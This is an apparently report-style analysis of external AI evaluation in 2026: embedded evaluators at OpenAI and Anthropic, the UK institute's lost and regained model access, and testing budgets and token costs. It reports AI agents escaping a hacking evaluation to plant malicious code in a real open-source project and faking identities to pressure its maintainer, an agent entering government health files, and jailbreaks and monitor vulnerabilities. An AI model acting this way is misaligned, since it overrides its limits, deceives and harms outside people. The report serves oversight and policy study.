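OpenAI had already tried placing evaluators inside the company. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers saw internal code and documentation and talked to some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and they worked on OpenAI devices that never left the premises. They found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI said it had since fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not checked the fixes.

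OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary on 22 October. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of its findings, and the agreement did not let the evaluators independently disclose what the redactions were. The public therefore learned less about the redactions than it had after the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, when the investigators could describe what was cut. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future. Anthropic had hosted a similar exercise earlier in the year, when a METR staff member spent three weeks testing some of its monitoring and security systems.

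On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's promise of access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data and monitoring systems. OpenAI presented the agreements as support for its commitments under the White House Accord.

| Evaluator | Task | Length and limits |
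|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI chooses which staff they may speak to |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | Narrower than METR had proposed; a second assessment, of monitoring, awaits agreement on its scope |
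| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Analysing models' internals during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but will publish some findings |

Some of this access is new and valuable. In May, Apollo asked for the same level of access as a company's own testers. It will now see training checkpoints, records of how OpenAI intervened in training, and behaviour that the monitors flagged. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but it cannot request them merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions.

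Few would call this employee-like access, however. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack and that only two seem able to talk to employees. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, welcomed the agreements but noted that none of them provides for checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. All three dismissed researchers said OpenAI was walking back Altman's pledge. OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for such placements, that it expects to deepen them, and that evaluators can ask to speak to more staff.

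Apollo can't publish anything it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an employee said that a monitoring system had been switched off for a week, Apollo would need either logs that prove it or OpenAI's confirmation. If Apollo had no logs and OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions, but could not publish the employee's account. The rule keeps rumours out of a public report, but it also makes failures that left no record the hardest to report.

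### Who chooses the reviewers and who can end the access

Anthropic has compared its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station inspectors permanently in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The daily work may well be similar, but a bank can't choose its supervisor or send the inspectors home. Anthropic and OpenAI chose their evaluators, and Reuters described no term that would oblige either company to keep them.

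Publicity is the strongest protection, because a company that threw out METR after announcing its arrival would attract a lot of attention, unlike the silent exit from the Frontier Risk Report. But OpenAI's agreements are short pilots, so it could end the access by not renewing them. Few people would notice, and OpenAI could attribute the decision to a change in research priorities.

Under Anthropic's tiers, a new evaluator works subject to the company's approval and can hope to publish freely only after building a relationship with it. Evaluators are therefore least free to criticise Anthropic while it is deciding whether to trust them. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", even if no one says so.

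Many companies remain outside these arrangements. The autumn negotiations that Reuters reported involved only Anthropic and OpenAI. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI also signed the White House Accord, but it lets each company decide what independent evaluation means. The companies that invite outside evaluators are probably more careful than average, so good results from Anthropic would be weak evidence about a developer that admits none.

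Much also depends on one non-profit, METR. It ran the Frontier Risk Report and works inside OpenAI. At Anthropic, it reviews risk reports, investigates incidents and has staff in the offices. Few others have this view across companies. If METR lost its independence or companies stopped letting it in, no evaluator with the same experience could take its place. One leak precaution under discussion in October would ban evaluators from working inside two companies at once, which could make comparisons between companies even harder.

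### Whether a reviewer inside a company stays independent

METR is better protected than most evaluators against financial pressure, and in August 2026 it reported about $71 million in new funding commitments over six months. But donors can't give it access to AI companies. The six people at Anthropic will spend months alongside colleagues whose work they have to criticise, and they will hear the reasons for each decision from the people who made it. This should make their reports more accurate, but it may also make them slower to call a decision reckless, as METR's restraint in the Frontier Risk Report suggests.

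The reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are some evidence against this worry. In May METR published its view that Anthropic's evidence did not support its conclusion, and reported the mistake in the survey. Five months later Anthropic gave METR more access than it had given anyone. Criticism evidently didn't end the relationship, and it may have made METR more useful to a company that wants the public to believe its reports.

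In all three reviews up to May, however, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, so the company could accept the criticism without changing its plans. A finding that a model was too dangerous to keep using would strain the arrangement much more. METR could publish that finding under its agreement with Anthropic, but the terms would not oblige Anthropic to act on it.

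## How the UK institute lost and regained early access in 2026

The evaluators who moved into Anthropic's and OpenAI's offices in the autumn of 2026 negotiated their terms with the companies. AISI is part of the British government, and that year it learned that its access to American models depended on the US government as well as the companies. British officials have confirmed parts of this account on the record, but other parts, including the White House's role, come from unnamed officials.

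### Mythos Preview in April

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. It withheld the model from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access to help them secure their software. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times story published in The Star. AISI published its findings six days after the announcement.

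AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also ran it on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16.

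The model failed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which concerns industrial control systems. It got stuck on the ordinary IT parts, so the failure revealed little about its skill with industrial equipment. AISI's networks also had no defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended business networks once it had a way in, but said it could not tell how the model would do against good defences. CEPA, a Washington think tank, later wrote that the institute had warned that Mythos could hack into previously secure critical infrastructure, a claim that goes well beyond AISI's published results.

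The British government used the work almost immediately. On 15 April, eight days after Anthropic's announcement, Kendall and Jarvis (2026) told company leaders in *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* that AI models were becoming able to do hacking work that used to require rare expertise. Liz Kendall was then the technology secretary and Dan Jarvis a Cabinet Office minister.

In May AISI tested a newer checkpoint. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reported that it finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to give a precise rate, and two equally good checkpoints would still show a gap this large in the newer one's favour on The Last Ones nearly one time in five. Completing Cooling Tower was new, though, and AISI could learn this only because Anthropic let it test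 a model that was not on sale.

### The export controls of June

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), describes its main provision as a "voluntary" preview that gives the US government access to certain new models before any other trusted partner. A classified threshold determines which models qualify. On the same day Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries.

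A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released one new model in two versions. Claude Fable 5, with strong safeguards, went on general sale, while Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Glasswing partners. A minister told the House of Lords that AISI had tested both before release.

Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, sent Anthropic an export-control directive on 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

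According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Lutnick's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood it to be a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon researchers had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic replied that less capable, publicly available models could find the same flaws, and that applying this standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

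In its defence, Anthropic also said that AISI, the US government and several private firms had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. This didn't prevent the directive. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records the Lords debate on 16 June, in which one peer said AISI had found ways round the safeguards before launch, including some that could yield instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the model anyway. He wanted AISI to have a legal power to delay launches. The minister answered that AISI had tested both models and that the government had advised companies on protecting themselves. She neither confirmed nor denied the peer's account of the findings. His account is compatible with Anthropic's, since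 a narrow jailbreak can be serious without being universal.

Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, and the US government lifted the controls on 30 June. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce". The government had already approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations on 26 June, while Anthropic was still negotiating access for Glasswing's foreign partners.

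AISI presumably lost access to Mythos 5 on 12 June along with everyone else. On 6 August, Dunton (2026) reported in *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* that AISI's tests of Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had led to an incident, so AISI had Mythos 5 again by about the end of July. The interruption therefore lasted at most about seven weeks, and it came after AISI had finished its pre-release tests.

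The end of the dispute changed Anthropic's obligations more than AISI's access. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised the US government "expanded early access" to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, technical staff to help its testers, and a large allocation of computing power. Anthropic made no comparable promise to AISI in that document.

The administration had also asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) cited a CNBC report that the government now had to approve the partner lists for Glasswing and a similar OpenAI programme. CNBC's report was based on two unnamed people. The White House called participation voluntary.

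### Mythos 5.1 goes only to American organisations

On 1 September Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 to everyone and Claude Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, as Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported. The Financial Times then reported that AISI had not received Mythos 5.1 for testing, although similar American organisations had. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of testing before a release. British officials told the Financial Times they saw a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies.

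In a letter to a parliamentary committee that month, AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed that AISI did not have the model and that, as Anthropic had made clear, no organisation outside the United States did. He added that AISI still had early access to some of the world's most capable models and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Mint quotes him as saying that AISI's "trusted relationships" let it test models representing "industry-wide capability jumps". This wording lets him treat Mythos 5.1 as a smaller, less important step, though he did not say so directly.

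Press reports did not name the committee. It may have been the Business and Trade Committee, whose chair, Liam Byrne, was already pressing AISI on another matter. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) complained to de Zoete on 7 September that AISI had taken almost two months to respond to a request for a meeting and had offered a date when Parliament was not sitting. He asked for a reply by 15 September.

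Anthropic said Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations, but gave no reason for the restriction in that statement. It is unclear whether Anthropic alone decided to leave AISI out. The government may have approved the list of partners, as CNBC's sources said it did for Glasswing. Anthropic did not answer ITPro's request for comment.

AISI could still use Fable 5.1, like any other customer. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had been the same model with different safeguards, and the 5.1 pair probably were too. But the customer version blocks many of the hacking and biology requests that AISI would want to test, so testers learn more from it about the safeguards than about the underlying model.

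### The White House request

Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from AISI until the US government had reviewed them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates American cybersecurity policy. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* describes Politico's sources as one person familiar with the matter and one senior administration official. A British official then confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose story Business Standard carried.

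The senior official said the White House wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. It also considered itself entitled to go first "because they're American companies", and the official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg, and Anthropic and the White House did not respond, so neither the administration nor either company defended or denied the request on the record.

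The timing was awkward for Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, who was at the United Nations General Assembly in New York promoting a leading role for AISI in global AI safety. He had met Trump two days earlier. Burnham proposed a "single set of global principles and standards", and Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme". On 23 September Australia had disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into files on a government health portal in June, which strengthened the case both for caution about new models and for testing them in more than one country.

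The request may not be the reason Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. Mint wrote that Anthropic "appears to have followed the request so far", but no report gives the date of the request, and OpenAI let AISI test GPT-6 Astra around the time that Anthropic left the institute out. If the policy already covered every new frontier model, as the official said, either the Americans had finished with Astra before AISI began or OpenAI had not followed the policy. Anthropic may have gone further than OpenAI because of the June directive, or because Mythos 5.1 had weaker safeguards than a model for general sale, but the published evidence doesn't show which.

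### The reversal in October

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had withdrawn the request. American developers could now give AISI early access without getting into trouble with the government, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters summary in The Straits Times. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment. As reported, the change removed an obstacle but did not oblige either company to share anything.

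The next day, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, "including Gemini 4 Argon". According to a Reuters story in the Indian Express, he did not name all of them. The only one he named is Google's, and the reported White House request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, so his announcement does not show that either of those companies had resumed sharing. Narayan said conversations with the Americans had made him "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest models. He also said that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

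Ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access beyond Mythos 5.1, so it is hard to say how long the episode lasted. The 17 days that some writers give is the time between the Politico and Telegraph stories. The time from the launch of Mythos 5.1 to the Telegraph story was 40 days. The dates of the White House's request and its withdrawal are not public, so the restriction could have lasted longer or shorter than either figure.

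### Who should test an American model first

There is a reasonable security argument for the American position. A new model may find unrepaired flaws in software, and whoever has the model first can exploit them first. An agency responsible for American systems would want to find and fix those flaws before anyone else gets the model. Each extra organisation that holds the model in the meantime adds some risk of a leak or an accident, especially if the organisation has a helpful-only version.

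AISI's summer tests give this argument some support. Around the end of July, agents running on Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol escaped the limits of a routine hacking evaluation. They tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake online identities to press its maintainer to accept it. On 1 October AISI described the security changes it had made and the work that remained. But American companies had similar accidents, including the Hugging Face attack and the break-ins by Anthropic's models. These failures are a reason to require secure test environments everywhere, but little reason to distinguish between testers by nationality.

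Britain wants early access because a model released in the United States affects British networks just as quickly. A government that tests before release can warn its hospitals and banks before criminals have the tool. In April, AISI's early access helped ministers warn businesses within eight days. CEPA says other governments don't want to rely on companies' claims or on classified American assessments. A British spokesperson said the risks "do not stop at national borders".

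The US government could meet part of this need by sharing its results with the UK. The two governments' institutes work together and published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July. But the June executive order relies on a classified threshold, and AISI can't check an American conclusion it isn't allowed to see in full. A second institute is also useful partly because it runs different tests. On 28 September, four days after the Politico story, AISI reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models.

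How much the disagreement matters in practice depends heavily on how long the US review takes, because the reported request was for a delay, not a permanent refusal. If a company finishes a model three weeks before launch and the US review takes three days, AISI still has more than two weeks, enough for its standard tests. If the review takes two weeks, AISI has one week left, barely enough for its lightest set of tests. A review of more than a week would leave AISI no time at all if it had only the eight days it was given for Claude Opus 4.5. Letting both governments test at the same time would avoid the problem, but the request ruled this out.

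Once a model is on general sale, there is little security reason to keep it from AISI, because hackers anywhere can buy it. Withholding it protects American systems only in the days before launch, when AISI's work is most useful. The security argument is stronger for a model like Mythos 5.1, which never went on general sale. But the danger still comes from the model reaching someone hostile or careless, and the White House didn't explain publicly why AISI posed a greater risk than the American organisations that got it.

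### Why the companies went along

Anthropic was legally required to comply with the June directive, while the September request was apparently not binding. The request still carried weight with companies that had watched Washington take Anthropic's two newest models offline with a single letter. RUSI observes that "what is offered voluntarily can also be commanded", that being a trusted partner of the US government can bring contracts, and that a company negotiating alone has little leverage to refuse. The Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over how the military could use its models.

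AISI has no regulatory power, so a developer that refuses to work with it risks critical headlines and the loss of some goodwill, while one that ignores Washington could lose access to its customers abroad overnight. When the two governments disagree, a company acting in its own interest will usually side with the American one, however much it values AISI's advice.

Better relations with the companies can therefore only partly protect AISI's access. By all accounts those relations were good. AISI had tested every earlier Anthropic model in the Mythos line, and Anthropic had cited AISI's work in its own defence, but neither helped AISI get Mythos 5.1. A British law requiring companies to submit models for testing would give them a reason to resist American pressure, but it could also subject them to contradictory orders from two governments.

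AISI has spread its risk by working with more developers. It deepened its partnership with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and announced one with Microsoft in May 2026. Google DeepMind is based in London, but its parent is American, as are Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. If the US government extended its request to all of them, AISI would have few frontier models to test before release, apart from any that Chinese developers agreed to share.

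### Which tests AISI lost

The table lists what is known about AISI's access to each model, since similar names have caused some confusion. For example, AISI received Mythos Preview in April, but ITPro says it received Mythos 5.

| Model | Date in 2026 | AISI's testing | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Announced 7 April | Tested; findings published six days later | AISI's own report |
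| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Released 9 June | Tested both before release | Minister in the Lords |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Released 1 September | No access before release | De Zoete's letter |
| GPT-6 Astra | Released in September | Tested before release | De Zoete's letter and the Cabinet Office |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Released 22 September | Unknown | Press reports inferred a loss from the White House request |
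| Gemini 4 Argon | Tests announced 12 October | Under way by then | Narayan |

Mythos 5.1 is the only model for which AISI is confirmed to have lost early access. AISI may also have lost early access to the three models of 22 September, but the evidence is weaker. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month, but it relied on the Politico report, and neither company confirmed the claim. By mid-November, AISI's *Blog* listed its work on GPT-6 Astra but nothing on Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6 Luna. That is weak evidence that AISI missed the September models, because it keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain agencies and companies.

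If AISI did miss Opus 5.5, that may be the more serious gap. On the benchmarks in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off scored higher than Mythos 5.1 on two hacking tests (67.6% to 61.7% on one of them) and one protein design test. Anthropic put Opus 5.5 on general sale, so anyone who got round its safeguards would have had a more capable tool than Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had kept inside the United States three weeks earlier.

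The British government could settle the question by publishing which models AISI tests and when, but it has chosen not to. In January an MP asked whether AISI had received early access to the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. Narayan (2026) replied in *Artificial Intelligence* that the government does not give a "running commentary" on models being tested. This discretion may help AISI keep the companies' trust, but it also means AISI could lose access to a model without Parliament or the public finding out.

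## Staff, money and computing at the British and American institutes

Even with early access to a model, an institute can run only the tests that its staff, money and computers allow. AISI is among the best-funded government testers in the world. CAISI has about an eighth of AISI's budget, although the US government wants the first look at American models.

### What AISI has

The AI Security Institute (AISI) started in 2023 with £100 million of public money, about ten times the budget of its American counterpart, according to TIME. It says it now gets £66 million a year. Britain's science and technology department set aside £240 million for AISI in its research budget for the four years to March 2030, an average of £60 million a year (DSIT, 2026). Unless other parts of government add to this, AISI will be able to buy less each year as prices rise.

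By the time DSIT published its accounts in July 2026, UK AISI had tested more than 30 advanced models, up from 16 in January 2025, an increase of roughly one a month. Companies release models faster than that. In September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic alone launched six, counting Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 separately. Released models may also need testing again. The reasons UK AISI gave in 2024 include new tools such as web search, a longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once), and better agent software from outside the company.

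AISI has more than 100 technical staff. Apart from senior leaders, they earn at most £145,000 (about $195,000). The Star reported that many gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies for what some called a government "tour of duty". AISI has recruited well, but it depends on people who can afford the lower pay and who may not stay long.

AISI also has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing. Its researchers can use it to run open-weight models or train small models for experiments, but not to run Claude or GPT models, whose weights stay on the companies' computers.

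### CAISI's agreements and legal standing

On 5 May 2026 CAISI, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its existing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit the Trump administration's AI policy. Meta was not among the five companies. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, including some of unreleased advanced models.

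Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards. Their agreements with CAISI also support testing in classified settings, with evaluators from other agencies. British testers promised in 2023 to keep classified information out of the companies' models, so on subjects such as nuclear weapons, CAISI may be able to ask questions that AISI had to replace with substitutes.

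The companies can withdraw from these agreements at any time, and CAISI can neither demand documents nor delay a release, according to The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models*. CAISI also lacks permanent legal standing, as Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* noted. A 2025 U.S. Department of Commerce statement by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, set its present remit, which includes making voluntary agreements with developers. A later secretary could presumably change it the same way. A bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte would establish CAISI in law and authorise its funding, but it is still at an early stage, having been approved by the House science committee on 25 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

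CAISI's leadership has been just as unsettled. In April 2026 the White House pushed out CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, had given up Anthropic shares and moved across the country to take the job. White House officials were reportedly worried about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. Morris reported in *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment* that Burns's successor, Chris Fall, also left. The head of NIST, Arvind Raman, became acting director.

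By November CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and still had no permanent leader. It had also stopped publishing its research, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, which cited two former officials as saying that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. In October CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Cairncross's office reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from AISI.

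Senator Budd, a Republican, had written to both men on 26 June about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its test results (Budd, 2026). CAISI and AISI still published their joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July, so any such order did not stop all publication. But if CAISI now publishes mainly on Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can test, the public learns little from CAISI's early access to American ones.

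The move towards the White House could also help CAISI. In July Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* described the agency as sidelined and only peripherally involved in the decisions to restrict Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Staff who work for the president's advisers might have more influence and a better chance of a larger budget, but they would find it harder to publish findings that embarrassed the administration or a company it favoured.

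### CAISI's budget

Congress gave CAISI $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year. IFP (the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank) put its resources at about $15 million, because it could also draw on half of a $10 million government loan. NIST planned to raise CAISI's funding from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal 2027 if Congress agreed, according to its June presentation, *Budget updates and discussion* (2026). IFP estimated that CAISI needed $84 million a year to do everything the administration had asked of it, and $26 million for a minimal version. Matching Britain's spending as a share of the government's total budget would take $850 million.

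Its staff numbers are less clear. The Next Web reported fewer than 200, but a staff near that size seems too large for the budget. IFP put the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year, so $15 million would pay for at most 43, with nothing left for computing or contractors.

| | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Annual funding | £66 million (about $88 million) | $10 million from Congress; about $15 million with the loan |
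| Future funding | £240 million over four years | $28 million planned for fiscal 2027, if Congress agrees |
| Technical staff | More than 100 | At most about 43 on IFP's costs |
| Pay | Up to £145,000, except for senior leaders | About $195,000 at the top of the ordinary federal scale |
| Testing so far | More than 30 models by July 2026 | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026 |
| Power to demand a model | None | None |

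CAISI's count of evaluations includes tests done after release and may count the same model more than once, so it does not show that CAISI has examined more models than AISI.

### Why testing costs more as models improve

An agent works on a task until it succeeds, gives up or reaches the token limit testers have set. A run that reaches the limit counts as a failure, even if the agent would have solved the task with a few more tokens. Testers therefore have to decide how much to spend before they conclude that a model can't do something.

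AISI studied how much this choice matters. *More compute, more capability* reports that the institute's researchers raised the token limit step by step and recorded how models' scores changed in hacking, software engineering, mathematics, academic questions and healthcare. The models included GPT-5, GPT-5.5 and three versions of Claude, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*. MLex summarised the study on 3 July in *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

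Models solved about 8% of AISI's hacking tasks only when they could use 10 million tokens or more, and some tasks took up to 50 million. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on two software benchmarks. No model completed The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network, with a limit below 30 million tokens.

The token limit also changed the estimates of time horizon, which AISI defined here as the length of hacking task that a model completes 80% of the time. For the most capable models, the estimate rose from roughly two hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. Progress over the past year looked about 60% faster with the higher limit, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens. A government that relied on the cheaper tests would underestimate both what models can do and how quickly they are improving.

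The effect did not appear on a healthcare benchmark, where every model stopped improving within its usual limit. AISI thinks extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running the code it has written. Newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks.

Longer tasks are the main reason for the rising cost. AISI compared the tokens used in the cheapest successful run on each of 78 hacking tasks and 211 software tasks from METR with the time a skilled person would need. Each doubling of that time multiplied the tokens by about 1.6 to 2. AISI had earlier estimated that models' time horizons in hacking were doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate they grow nearly sixfold in a year, and testing a model on the longest tasks it can manage takes about 3.5 to 6 times as many tokens. Falling prices per token will offset some of this increase.

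Repeated runs multiply the cost. If an institute ran those 78 hacking tasks ten times each, at an illustrative price of $5 per million tokens, a limit of 2.5 million tokens per run would keep the cost to at most about $10,000. With a limit of 50 million, testing one model in one subject would cost up to $195,000. At the higher limit, testing a dozen models a year would cost up to $2.3 million, nearly a quarter of what Congress gives CAISI.

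Staff time is harder to economise on. UK AISI found that models went from completing apprentice-level hacking tasks in 2023 to completing tasks that usually require ten years' experience in 2025. Few people can write and check such tests, and they are expensive to employ. IFP points out that staff also have to read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to see whether it found a real solution, succeeded by brute force or failed because the question was faulty. At $350,000 a year per person, each day of this work costs about $1,400. Other models can do some of the reading, but GPT-5.6 Sol made enough mistakes in the Hugging Face investigation that people had to check its work.

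Testing many agents at once also raises costs. The attack on Hugging Face depended on agents finding one another and sharing what they had learned, which tests of a single agent can't reveal. Each run of a test with 100 agents costs 100 times as much as a run with one. Larger tests also need better containment, as AISI learned when its own test agents targeted a real software project in the summer.

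Proving that a danger exists can still take little time or money. The Star reported in May that AISI's red team got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours. At the illustrative price, a criminal who allowed 50 million tokens per attempt would spend at most $250 each time, and would need only one success. But an institute that wants to say a model can't do something has to pay for many failed attempts at a high token limit.

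UK AISI now tests frontier models at several limits and is trying to find the smallest one that gives a reliable answer. It is also developing ways to predict the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones. Its open-source tool optstop ends a test once the estimate is precise enough. These methods will save money, but they can't extend a short testing window. If a developer gives AISI three working days, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.6, some of the longest runs may not finish.

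### Free model use and former company staff

Testing with high token limits gives developers another kind of influence, because before a model's release even a well-funded institute can't use more tokens than the developer allows. METR used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models for free in its six-day investigation. It is unclear how much of their model use AISI and CAISI get free. A company could make a model look less capable by keeping the usage cap low, without refusing access or interfering with any test. No published evidence shows that a developer has done this on purpose. Evaluators can help protect readers from misleading results by reporting the token limit with every score, as AISI now recommends.

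The institutes also hire from the companies they test. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, led OpenAI's governance team, and its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These people know how companies build models and get the most out of them, which an institute would take years to learn from outside. They may also have friends at the companies, share their assumptions or hope to return, and anyone on a two-year appointment has a reason not to antagonise a future employer.

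Giving up shares removes one conflict of interest. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, was an early backer of Anthropic and sold his stake after joining the institute. He called the decision "expensive", and Anthropic's valuation has since risen greatly. But selling shares doesn't remove the conflict created by the prospect of a future job at a developer. Governments could bar testers from joining a developer for a year or two after they leave, but such a rule would put off applicants who already accept much lower pay. Burns's removal showed that suspicion of industry ties can also do harm. If past work at an AI company disqualifies a director even after he gives up his shares, few people who understand frontier models can run an institute.

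Public funding is the institutes' main protection against direct financial pressure. The British AI Security Institute (AISI) has enough computing resources to develop methods on open-weight models without asking a company, but it still depends on developers for knowledge of their own models. AISI says its collaborations give it "privileged access" to companies' development approaches. The Star reports that its researchers do not receive information about how top models are trained. Both could be true if companies explain their general methods but withhold the details.

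### Testing every release or improving the tests

Neither institute can examine every release in depth, and time spent testing new models leaves less time to develop better tests. But frequent testing shows trends that a few selected models would miss, and it can produce urgent warnings, as AISI's work on Mythos Preview did in April. A company's description of a model is a poor guide to which releases an institute can skip. For example, Claude Opus 5.5, which went on general sale, scored higher on some hacking tests than the restricted Mythos 5.1.

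Research on testing methods takes longer to produce results, but it improves every later test. Without a reliable way to handle models that recognise tests, running more tests may only make a wrong answer more precise. AISI already divides its effort between testing and research. It has more than £15 million for outside research grants, and it reported in February that its Alignment Project, which funds work on making models behave as intended, had reached £27 million with contributions from partners.

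IFP's plan for CAISI budgets more for developing evaluations and standards ($24.6 million) than for running evaluations and monitoring the field ($13.7 million). It assumes that many tests will last for years before they need major updates, so CAISI could later move staff from building tests to running them. This looks optimistic, because AISI's expert-level hacking exercises went from unsolved to mostly solved in about a year. If an institute stopped building harder tests, every new model would soon pass the ones it had.

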